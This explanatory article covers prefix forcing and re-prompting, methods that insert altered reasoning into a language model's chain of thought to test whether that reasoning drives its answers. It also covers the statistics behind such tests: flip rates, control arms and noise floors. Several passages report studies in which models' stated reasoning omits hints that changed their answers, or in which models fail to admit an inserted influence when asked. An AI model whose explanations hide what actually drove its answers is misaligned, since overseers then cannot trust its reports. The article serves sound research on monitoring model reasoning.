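# Prefix Forcing and Re-prompting: Testing Whether a Model's Stated Reasoning Drives Its Answer

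## Why researchers insert text into a model's reasoning

Prefix forcing and re-prompting test whether a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, has any effect on the answer. A model could write a plausible derivation but reach its answer some other way, so an experimenter supplies different reasoning, usually with a mistake in it, and checks whether the answer changes. In prefix forcing, the experimenter puts this text into the model's own unfinished output, and the model continues as if it had written the text itself. In re-prompting, the experimenter puts the text into a new prompt, usually in the user's message, and the model then answers.

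Many researchers already treat a model's chain of thought as a true account of how it reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify excerpts from each. They found that 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, used the chain for purposes that require it to be a true account, such as diagnosing a model's errors or supporting a claim of safe oversight. These figures are estimates because they rely on GPT-4o's classifications.

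### Tokens, turns and the thinking block

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, roughly three or four characters of English according to *Key Concepts* in the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models. At each step, the model processes the whole sequence so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

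Suppose a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. The options are (A) 10:55, (B) 11:05, (C) 11:15 and (D) 11:25. A model might write: "85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes. One hour after 9:40 is 10:40. Twenty-five minutes after 10:40 is 11:05." It then answers (B). The quoted sentences are the chain of thought. Once the model has written "1 hour 25 minutes", that text is part of the input for every later token, and the model can use it to work out the arrival time. Splitting a problem into smaller ones in this way often improves accuracy.

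A chat is also a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library for language models, describes how a chat template turns a list of messages into that sequence. Each message has a role. The system message holds general instructions, the user's messages hold the input, and the assistant's messages hold the model's output. Special tokens mark where turns begin and end, and these differ between models, even between chat models built on the same base model. To get a reply, the software typically adds the tokens that open an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead.

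Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought by default, also separate the chain from the reply. In Qwen's template, special tokens open and close a thinking block inside the assistant's turn, before the reply. OpenAI's documented format for its gpt-oss models has an "analysis" channel for the chain and a "final" channel for the answer. Both companies advise developers to drop the thinking from earlier turns, with an exception for tool use. When a model gets a second question, its earlier chain is therefore not normally in the sequence unless somebody puts it back.

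The markers show whose turn it is, but within the assistant's turn, no marker separates tokens the model generated from tokens an experimenter typed in. This makes prefix forcing possible, although the wording may give clues about which tokens were inserted.

### Two paths to the answer

When the model comes to write the letter of its answer, the sequence contains both the question and the chain. Information can reach the answer along two paths:

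- question → chain of thought → answer
- question → answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls the route through the chain of thought the "mediated path" and the direct route a "shortcut". A single answer may draw on both.

Researchers cannot tell which path the model used by reading the chain. One model might be unable to do the train sum without writing it out, while another gets 11:05 straight from the question and writes the steps because its training rewarded step-by-step replies. Their transcripts could be identical. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that reasoning that comes before an answer need not have caused it. Collecting many transcripts does not help much either. Correct chains tend to go with correct answers, but an easy question would produce both even if the chain had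 no effect on the answer.

Jia and colleagues express this with three properties, writing P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer. A chain is *sufficient* if H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain, is low. It is *complete* if I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is known. It is *necessary* if the answer depends causally on the chain. The correct chain for the train question is sufficient because it ends with 11:05, and it would be just as sufficient if the model had never used it. To test necessity, researchers change C and observe whether A changes.

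To test whether a model's chain of reasoning affects its answer, an experimenter has to change the chain from outside. If the experimenter writes the chain by hand and keeps the question the same, the question no longer determines what the chain contains. The question can still affect the answer directly, but it is the same with the original and altered chains, so any difference between the two answers must come from the chain or from chance variation in sampling.

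Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, turned this into a measurement with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. They started with a question X₀ and its chain R₀, then wrote a slightly different question X₁ and collected the chain R₁ that goes with it. In one of their examples X₀ asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and X₁ replaces Vulcan with Neptune. Let Y₀₁ be the answer to X₀ when the model gets the chain R₁, and let the other subscripts work the same way. With answers scored for correctness:

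- indirect effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁], where the question stays and the chain changes
- direct effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀], where the chain stays and the question changes

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the indirect effect for ChatGPT was 56.3 points and the direct effect about 1. For GPT-4, they were 21 and 30. ChatGPT's answers therefore depended almost entirely on the chain, while GPT-4's depended somewhat more on the question. Both models are old now, but the difference shows that a result for one model may not hold for another, even on the same problems.

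A small indirect effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have processed the chain and corrected the mistake before answering.

### Influence, faithfulness and admission

An insertion experiment directly tests only the claim that the text *influences* the answer. Two other claims often accompany this one, but either can be false even when the text does influence the answer. The first is that the text is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. The second is that the model *reports* the influence, meaning that it names the text as the reason when asked why it gave that answer.

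A chain of thought can influence a model's answer and still be unfaithful. Suppose the prompt for the train question includes a remark that a professor favours (C). The model writes that 85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, derives 11:15 and answers (C). The false step may well influence the answer, since the model might have answered (B) without it. But the chain omits the remark that caused the false step, so Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful. They set four conditions for a faithful chain: the individual steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every critical cause, and it must be sound by normal standards. They call the four jointly necessary but concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

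The contested condition is that a chain must disclose every cause. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain is a compressed summary of a computation spread across a network, so leaving something out makes it incomplete rather than unfaithful. They gave hints to three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched to the hinted option, the chain never mentioned the hint. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots. In many settings the answer changed more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%, so a fair number of the chains had influenced the answer despite omitting the hint.

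This disagreement is only partly about the word "faithful". Zaman and Srivastava also drew repeated samples, reasoning that if a chain leaves out the hint only to be brief, a few more tries should produce one that mentions it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one chain from Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it rose to nearly 0.9 within 16 tries. Extra samples barely helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark beside the option. Brevity therefore seems a fair explanation for leaving out the professor's opinion, but a poor one for leaving out the other hints.

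Stated reasoning could also be faithful without influencing the answer. A model might internally convert 85 minutes to 1 hour 25 minutes, add it to 9:40, get 11:05, and then write out exactly those steps. The description would be accurate, but deleting it would not change the answer. The definitions of Barez and colleagues and Jia and colleagues exclude this chain because they require the answer to depend causally on the stated reasoning. The chain could count as faithful under the looser definition, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects the process behind the answer, but an insertion test would not detect that.

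Text inserted into a model's reasoning can change its answer without the model acknowledging the influence when asked. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted into the thinking block a statement of intent to leave out the most predictable name, with either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a mild one. DeepSeek-R1 included that name in 99.7% of lists without the insertion and in 26.4% with the absurd reason. When asked why the name was missing, R1 gave the inserted reason 5.1% of the time. Qwen3-235B did so 17.9% of the time for absurd reasons and 70.9% for mild ones.

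The influence result is very strong, but the admission rates need more care. The paper says in one place that the follow-up went to samples where the answer had changed, and in another that it went to all 30,000 samples with an insertion. If it went to all of them, some models had to explain why a name was missing when it was actually on their list, and the rates come out too low. The test also assumes that the earlier thinking block is still in the sequence at the follow-up, which standard templates do not guarantee. It was there in at least one case, since a printed reply describes the inserted text in detail. Hao and colleagues write that models "conceal" the influence, but the rates alone show only that the explanations left it out.

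### Names for the procedures

The terms vary from paper to paper. Software guides use the word "prefilling", which *AuditBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of finding hidden behaviours in models, describes as making the response begin with text that someone else chose. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "prefill" more broadly, for any text in the assistant's past messages that the model did not generate. Hao and colleagues call their method "thought injection". This is easily confused with the "injected thought" in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which is a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activations, not inserted text.

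*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) uses the term "corruption study" for experiments that replace steps of a chain with errors and measure the loss of accuracy. That term doesn't specify where the text goes. Garcia also distinguishes between a model generating a chain and reading a finished one, and the model may treat the text differently in each case. The terms "prefix forcing" and "re-prompting" do specify where the text goes. In both methods, *inserted text* means the supplied reasoning.

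### One wrong chain in two places

For the train question, suppose researchers insert this text: "85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. One hour after 9:40 is 10:40. Thirty-five minutes after 10:40 is 11:15." Only the first sentence is wrong, and the rest follows correctly from it. The model's *baseline answer*, which it gives without the insertion, is (B). The *target answer*, which the inserted text implies, is (C).

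| Place in the sequence | Prefix forcing | Re-prompting |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn, complete | A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive? (A) 10:55 (B) 11:05 (C) 11:15 (D) 11:25 | A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive? (A) 10:55 (B) 11:05 (C) 11:15 (D) 11:25. Here is some reasoning: *85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. One hour after 9:40 is 10:40. Thirty-five minutes after 10:40 is 11:15.* Which option is correct? |
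| Assistant's turn, still open | *85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. One hour after 9:40 is 10:40. Thirty-five minutes after 10:40 is 11:15.* | Nothing yet |
| What the model adds | More reasoning or an answer, straight after the last word | A new reply, with or without its own chain first |

The position of inserted text changes who appears to have written it. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues put the same hint, to leave Lincoln off a list, in different places. The model wrote that the user wanted Lincoln excluded when the hint was in the user's message, but wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" when it was in the thinking block.

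For prefix forcing, the software must leave the assistant's turn open by removing the end-of-turn marker. With a reasoning model, the position of the inserted text also matters. According to Hugging Face, text placed in the ordinary reply closes the thinking block before the model starts, while text placed in the reasoning field leaves it open. The experimenter can then allow *free continuation*, in which the model reasons further and may correct the claim that 85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. For a *forced answer*, the experimenter instead closes the block and starts the answer line, so the model only has to write an option letter.

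If the model now answers (C), its answer has flipped and it has adopted the target. If it answers (A) or (D), its answer has flipped without adoption, and the cause may be something other than the content of the inserted text. Repeating the test over many questions gives a flip rate and an adoption rate. Interpreting either rate requires a *control arm*, in which the experimenter inserts text that should not change the answer, such as the model's own unedited chain ending in 11:05. If answers change there too, the procedure itself is disturbing the model.

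## How flip rate and adoption rate are calculated

Suppose an experimenter runs an insertion test on N questions. For each question, a₀ is the baseline answer, a₁ is the answer after insertion, and t is the target answer. The experimenter picks a target that differs from the baseline answer, because if the model already answers (C), the experimenter cannot tell whether text arguing for (C) had any effect.

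- flip rate F = (number of questions where a₁ ≠ a₀) / N
- adoption rate A = (number of questions where a₁ = t) / N

Since t differs from a₀, every adoption is also a flip, so A cannot exceed F. The difference F − A is the share of questions on which the model flips to a third answer, such as 10:55 or 11:25 in the train question. The model may have tried and failed to repair the mistake, the insertion may have disrupted its reasoning, or the model may have drawn a different answer by chance. Yes/no questions have no third answer, so F and A are equal for them.

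Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, report both quantities under other names: their "Fidelity" is 1 − F and their "Bias Rate" is A. They took finished chains from Qwen3-8B, inserted a sentence stating a wrong answer at the start, middle or end, and had the model answer. Converted to flip and adoption rates, their results are:

| Task | Flip rate | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
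| AIME (competition mathematics) | 7.2% | 0.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| MedCalc (clinical calculation) | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| RULER (finding facts in long documents) | 28.7% | 10.0% |

Most flips went to a third answer on all four tasks. How often a random flip would reach the target depends on the number of possible answers. GPQA questions have four options, so if flips landed at random on the other three, about 1.4% of answers would reach the target, barely below the observed 1.6%. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so a random flip would almost never reach the target.

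In this study, the target t had to differ from the correct answer but could match the model's baseline answer a₀. If it did, an unchanged answer would count as an adoption, and the adoption rate A could exceed the flip rate F. This cannot have happened often on GPQA, given the low adoption rate, and excluding questions where t equals a₀ would prevent it.

The same study tested methods that save memory by discarding part of the model's stored data about earlier tokens. With one of these methods, KNorm, the flip rate on AIME was 80.4% and the adoption rate was 0.7%. The model solved only 15.2% of the problems under KNorm even without an inserted claim, so most flips probably replaced one unreliable answer with another.

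### The noise floor

Answers can also change when the experimenter inserts nothing. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. Let pₐ be the probability that the model ends up with answer a. Two independent runs both give a with probability pₐ², so they agree with probability Σpₐ² and disagree with probability

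1 − Σpₐ²

If a question's three possible answers have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, two independent runs will give different answers with probability 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. The noise floor of the flip rate is therefore 34%, the rate expected if the insertion has no effect. The noise floor of the adoption rate is the probability that the model gives the target answer without the insertion, which is 10% if the target is one of the two less likely answers.

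Using the most common of many baseline answers as a₀, instead of a single baseline answer, lowers the flip rate's floor to 1 − 0.8, or 20%. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, removes nearly all the sampling noise. But when two answers are almost equally likely, a small change in wording can still change the model's answer, so the experiment needs a control arm.

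In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected questions that two small models got wrong once but answered correctly after a hint in the prompt, and kept the cases where the chain of thought never mentioned the hint. When they asked the same questions again without the hint, the models got 59% of them right on the first new try. The models gave two more wrong answers in a row on only 25% to 29% of the questions. Many of the flips that look like effects of the hint would evidently have happened without it.

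A high noise floor can also distort comparisons between methods. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had an Anthropic model put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, regenerate the later steps and answer. Answers changed on 9.6% of questions with an ordinary chain of thought, and on 28.7% and 33.6% with two methods that split the question into subquestions. They take the higher rates as evidence that the model relied more on its reasoning, which is plausible, but a method whose answers vary more from run to run would also produce more flips. Repeating each method with unaltered reasoning would separate the two explanations. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its comparisons involving Claude models, which used a temperature of 1 without the repeat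 runs needed to isolate the effect of randomness.

### Subtracting the control arm

The simplest correction is to subtract the rate in the control arm from the rate in the treated arm, where the model gets the altered reasoning:

- excess flip rate = F(treated) − F(control)
- excess adoption rate = A(treated) − A(control)

This invented experiment has 200 questions. The control arm uses the same questions, baseline answers and targets, but inserts the model's own unedited chain of thought.

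| Outcome | Altered reasoning | Control arm | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer flips | 90 (45%) | 20 (10%) | 35 points |
| Answer reaches the target | 70 (35%) | 6 (3%) | 32 points |
| Answer flips to a third option | 20 (10%) | 14 (7%) | 3 points |

After the control arm is subtracted, 32 of the 35 points are movement to the target, so the altered reasoning changed answers almost entirely in the direction it argued for. Without the control arm, the 20 third answers among the 90 flips (22%) would all look like disruption, even though the control arm produced 14 third answers too.

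The excess is the difference between two rates, so it does not show which 70 answers the altered reasoning changed. The altered reasoning might also have affected the answers to some of the 20 questions that flip in the control arm.

The control text determines what the subtraction removes. Reinserting the model's own chain accounts for sampling noise and the insertion procedure, but not for unfamiliar wording, which only the altered text contains. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also used paraphrases that keep a step's meaning. If a paraphrase changes the answer as much as a mistake does, the model is reacting to the new wording more than to the error.

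The model should also be equally free to vary its output in both arms. If it writes a whole new chain in one arm but only an option letter in the other, the arms have different noise floors and the subtraction is misleading.

### Repeated samples for each question

With one answer per question in each arm, an excess adoption rate of 32 points could mean that 64 of the 200 questions moved from never reaching the target to always reaching it. It could also mean that every question became 32 points more likely to reach it. To tell these apart, the experimenter samples each question many times in both arms and calculates

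Δ = p(t | altered reasoning) − p(t | control text)

The excess adoption rate estimates the average of Δ over all questions, but the individual values of Δ show how the effect varies from one question to the next.

Repeated sampling also shows effects that the flip rate doesn't show. Suppose a model answers yes to a question half the time, and an inserted argument makes it answer yes every time. Two runs without the argument disagree 50% of the time, and so do a run with it and a run without it. The excess flip rate is therefore zero, even though the probability of "yes" has risen by 50 percentage points.

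Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used this per-question measure to find questions on which a hint had an effect. They ran a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on each question 100 times with a hint favouring a wrong answer and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hinted answer became more than 10 points more likely. For an answer with a probability near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 / 100), or about 7 points, so a few questions may have passed the threshold by luck. The selection samples would overstate the hint's effect on those questions. Macar and colleagues avoided carrying that error forward by drawing new samples for the experiment that followed.

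Fewer samples may be enough for an average over many questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a different measure, the rate of unfaithful answers across pairs of questions, based on ten samples per question. Using five samples instead changed the rate by 0.4 points on average. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 13.1%, 13.7% and 12.7% at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The overall rate was stable, but that is little evidence that the estimate for any one question is precise.

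### How the choice of questions changes the rates

Many researchers keep only questions that the model answered correctly at baseline. Ye and colleagues do this so that a change after insertion reflects dependence on the reasoning and not a general inability to do the task. This filter also ensures that a wrong target differs from the baseline answer. However, some of the correct baseline answers were lucky, and the model will get some of those questions wrong on a second run whatever the inserted text contains. This raises the flip rate in both arms. Selecting questions based on several baseline runs reduces the problem.

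The filter can reverse the direction of a result. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-7B worked solutions in which a neutral sentence replaced the final answer line, then corrupted the last third of the steps. Over all 300 questions, accuracy rose by 11.7 points, with 45 questions going from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Among the 76 questions that the model had answered correctly both with and without the answer line, accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Eight of these answers became wrong, and none could improve because the filter had removed every question with a wrong answer.

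Choosing easy questions lowers the noise floor, but it may also lower the flip rate, since the model may not need the reasoning to answer them. When the model is uncertain, its answers are more sensitive to inserted text but also much noisier. For a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues chose eight prompts with variable answers because their method relies on that variation. The average rate of "yes" answers was 46.3%. A yes/no prompt at that average has a noise floor of almost 50%, so a flip rate from single runs would be nearly useless. Macar and colleagues instead measured the change in the probability of "yes".

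Excluding unreadable answers can also inflate the rates. Suppose that 40 of the 200 replies to the altered reasoning in the invented experiment contain no recognisable option. Dropping them raises the adoption rate from 35% (70/200) to 44% (70/160). The inserted text may have caused the unreadable replies, for instance by making the model reason until it ran out of tokens. It is safer to keep all 200 questions in the denominator and report unreadable replies as a separate outcome.

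The rules for reading an answer can matter just as much. In another of Garcia's tests, Qwen 2.5-7B received correct steps followed by a wrong final answer, and often repeated that answer with a stray minus sign. The adoption rate over 200 questions was 30% if the sign had to match and 100% if it did not. Garcia prefers the second figure, which seems reasonable because 67 of the model's 69 errors with intact solutions were also the right number with the wrong sign.

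### Testing the difference between arms

Because both arms use the same questions, the experimenter can compare them question by question. McNemar's test does this using only the questions whose outcomes differ between the arms. Let b be the number of questions that flip only with the altered reasoning and c the number that flip only in the control arm. If the altered reasoning made no difference, b and c should be about equal.

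In the invented experiment, 90 questions flip in the treated arm and 20 in the control arm. Suppose 15 flip in both. Then b = 75 and c = 5, and the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 70² / 80 ≈ 61

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is a very poor explanation here. The standard error of the excess is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, or about 3.7 points, so the 95% interval around the excess of 35 points is roughly 28 to 42. Researchers should publish b and c because the two flip rates alone are not enough for this calculation. With the same flip rates, the overlap of 15 could have been anything from 0 to 20.

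When counts are small, the exact version of the test uses the binomial distribution directly. In one comparison of 300 questions, Garcia found that 18 got worse and 6 got better, which gives p = 0.022. Two other comparisons each had 8 questions worse and none better, but the paper gives p = 0.0078 for one and p = 0.0039 for the other because the first value is two-sided and the second is one-sided.

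McNemar's test requires one pair of outcomes per question. Many experiments produce more, either by sampling repeatedly or by inserting text at several positions, as Ai and colleagues did with three positions per chain. Those answers are not independent, since a question that flips at one position is likely to flip at another. If each question has m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. With three positions and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is twice as large as it would be for independent answers.

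A bootstrap that resamples by question handles this. The experimenter draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and includes all the answers from both arms each time a question comes up. They calculate the excess, repeat the procedure perhaps 2,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The unit of resampling can change an interval's width a little or a lot. Angdembay and colleagues evaluated methods for detecting unfaithful chains, using about four chains per question from different models. For one detector, resampling by question gave an interval of 0.633–0.726, almost the same as the 0.633–0.721 from resampling individual chains. For another measure, resampling whole combinations of model and subject area widened the interval from 0.662–0.734 to 0.616–0.753. The wider interval is more relevant when applying the result to new models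 or subjects.

### Accuracy drop and changes in the whole distribution

Some studies report the loss of accuracy after insertion instead of a flip rate. The two are equal if every baseline answer was correct. Otherwise, the loss of accuracy can be smaller than the flip rate. Suppose that of the 90 flips in the invented experiment, 60 go from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right and 20 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls by (60 − 10)/200, or 25 percentage points, while the flip rate is 45%.

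Garcia also calculates a corrected adoption rate by subtracting question-only accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly without seeing any reasoning. This does not measure excess adoption, because it subtracts the rate of correct answers from the rate of answers that match a wrong target. For Qwen 2.5-32B, the adoption rate was 1% and question-only accuracy was 30%, so the corrected rate was −29 points, which mostly reflects how many questions the model can solve unaided. Subtracting the rate at which the model gives the same wrong answer in a control arm would avoid this problem.

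The broadest comparison uses the probabilities of all the answers. If they change from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), half the sum of the absolute changes is 0.4, so 40% of the probability has moved from one answer to another. Macar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σp₁ log(p₁/p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are an answer's probabilities in the two conditions being compared. In this example it is about 0.53 with natural logarithms. Both measures detect movement towards third answers as well as the target, but neither shows which answer gained. Sampling noise makes any two estimated distributions differ a little, so both measures tend to be above zero even when the text has no effect, and they need a control arm as much as the flip rate does.

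Researchers who can see a model's internal scores for each token can measure changes in its confidence even when its answer doesn't flip. Ye and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the correct answer and its closest rival, then calculated how much that gap shrank when they corrupted a step and cut off the rest of the chain. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, which had 99% accuracy on a set of logic problems, the average reduction was −52.5%. The negative value means that the gap grew when the reasoning was damaged, a change that researchers would probably have mostly missed if they had only counted flips.

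None of these measures shows where an answer went wrong. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), which studies models under pressure from a user to change their answers, criticises flip rates for combining cases where the reasoning itself goes wrong with cases where the chain reaches the right answer but the model then gives a different one. Separating these cases requires reading the chain as well as the final answer. After an insertion, this is possible only if the model has room to continue reasoning.

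## Prefix forcing: procedure and findings

In a prefix-forcing experiment, the experimenter usually starts by running the model normally and saving its chain of thought and baseline answer. The experimenter then puts all or part of that chain, usually altered, back into the assistant's turn and compares the model's new answer with the baseline.

### From a sampled chain to a second answer

For the train question, the procedure has five steps:

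1. Sample a chain. The model works through the sum and answers 11:05.
2. Split the chain into steps, often single sentences, and choose a cut point. Here the cut comes after "85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes."
3. Discard everything after the cut and, if the test requires it, edit what remains. Changing 25 to 35 introduces a mistake.
4. Put the result into an open assistant turn after the original question.
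5. Make the model answer immediately, or let it continue reasoning.

Truncating the chain tests whether the model needed the missing part. Editing a step in the truncated chain to make it false tests whether the false content changes the answer. The truncated but unedited chain is a good control for the edited one because both stop at the same place.

The cut point matters because a model may settle on an answer long before its chain ends. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model moved through a small grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal, writing a chain of thought before each move. They cut 1,276 of these chains at up to 80 points each and forced the model to choose a direction at every cut. The average probability of the direction it eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth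 of the chain to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median chain, the preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through. A mistake inserted after that point has to overturn an existing preference, so it will probably change the answer less often than the same mistake near the start.

### What a forced answer and a free continuation measure

Studies use different words to force an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 the start of an answer field, ending in an opening quotation mark, and let it generate one token at temperature 0. Okcu and colleagues added a fixed ending and read the probabilities of the four directions, which also shows changes too small to flip the answer. The result is the answer the model favours given the question and the text so far. The model cannot write a correction, although it may still disregard a mistake while processing the text.

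The forcing words could themselves change the answer. One check is to force an answer after the complete, unedited chain. This answer should match the baseline answer. In the grid experiment, the forced direction at the last cut matched the model's actual choice in all 1,276 decisions.

Forced answers are harder to interpret when the reasoning is cut off early. If the train chain stops after "85 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes", the model has to add the journey time to 9:40 without writing out the steps. A wrong answer could come from the false conversion or from the missing steps. Forcing an answer after the correct first sentence would show how often the missing steps alone cause errors.

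With free continuation, the model can write those steps. It may build on the mistake and reach 11:15, but it may also notice the error and repair it. The final answer therefore depends on both the influence of the inserted text and the model's ability to recover from it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sort the continuations into three groups:

- In *error propagation*, the model follows the altered step to a wrong answer.
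- In *self-correction*, it points out the mistake and recovers.
- In *silent bypass*, it carries on with correct reasoning as if the mistake were not there.

*RFEval* (2026), a test set for reasoning models, classes open self-correction as faithful and silent bypass as unfaithful, although both leave the answer unchanged. This makes sense because after a silent bypass, the written chain contains a false step that the answer does not follow from.

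Reasoning models often write an explanation after the thinking block, and they may depart from the block's conclusion as they write it. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore separates two kinds of dependence. "Intra-draft faithfulness" is whether the conclusion of the thinking block depends on the steps before it. "Draft-to-answer faithfulness" is whether the final answer depends only on the thinking block. The paper tests the second kind by comparing the answer the model gives after a free explanation with the answer it gives when forced to respond right after the thinking block. If the two differ, the model probably did some further reasoning in the explanation.

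### Lanham and colleagues' four tests

Much of this procedure comes from Lanham and colleagues, who tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 reasoning chains per question at temperature 0.8, averaging four sentences each, and then altered the chains in four ways.

In the truncation test, which they call "early answering", they gave the model none of its chain, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the answer stops changing early, the later sentences may be *post-hoc*, meaning the model wrote them after its answer was settled.

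To add a mistake, Lanham and colleagues had another language model rewrite one sentence of the chain with an error. The original model then continued from that sentence and answered. In their example, 24% of the people who own a television own at least four, but the rewritten sentence says 20%. The model calculates 6%, which is not among the options, and picks 4.67%. They write that in such cases the model often chooses the option closest to its result, although here 7.2% was slightly closer. They did not choose a target answer for each mistake in advance, so the test gives a flip rate but no adoption rate. They estimate that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake. The rest may have contained none, which would lower the flip rate.

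The other two tests checked whether a chain could improve accuracy through something other than its stated content. A model might encode useful information in its choice of words, so Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the start of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all tasks. The extra tokens might also help by giving the model more computation before it answers. To test this, the researchers replaced the chains with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for each question. Accuracy was no better than with no chain, and it fell slightly on two tasks. Both results concern a model from 2023 with short chains, so they may not hold for recent reasoning models.

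To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues calculated the *area over the curve*, or AOC. For chains with n sentences, let sₖ be the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer after k sentences as after all n. They plot sₖ against the percentage of the chain that the model received, and AOCₙ is the area between this curve and the line at 100%. The overall value is

AOC = Σ wₙ × AOCₙ

where wₙ is the share of chains that have n sentences.

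Since 1 − sₖ is the flip rate at cut k, the AOC is roughly the flip rate averaged over all cut points. Suppose four-sentence chains have flip rates of 50%, 40%, 30%, 10% and 0% when cut after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. Joining these points with straight lines gives an AOC of about 0.26. For the mistake test, the horizontal axis is the percentage of the chain that comes before the mistake.

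| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, added mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
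| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Having the full chain instead of none changed the answer on more than 60% of AQuA samples but on less than 10% for OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks. The model's accuracy without a chain predicts a task's AOC much better than the accuracy gained from the chain does. Except for TruthfulQA, the tasks that the model could do without a chain have the lowest AOC. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, even though the chain raised accuracy there by only one point. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on its chain when it cannot do the task otherwise.

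The comparison of model sizes fits this explanation. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models and easier sums both led to fewer changes. But less capable models also tend to give more variable answers, so part of the difference could be noise.

Noise probably affects the mistake test too. Its AOC is 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the truncation AOC on every task. False content may well change more answers than missing content, but the mistake test also resamples the rest of the chain at a temperature of 0.8, which alone would flip some answers. For the paraphrasing test, Lanham and colleagues plot how often two independent chains would agree by chance. They do not subtract such a baseline from the AOC values for added mistakes, so the 0.07 for ARC Easy could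 be mostly noise.

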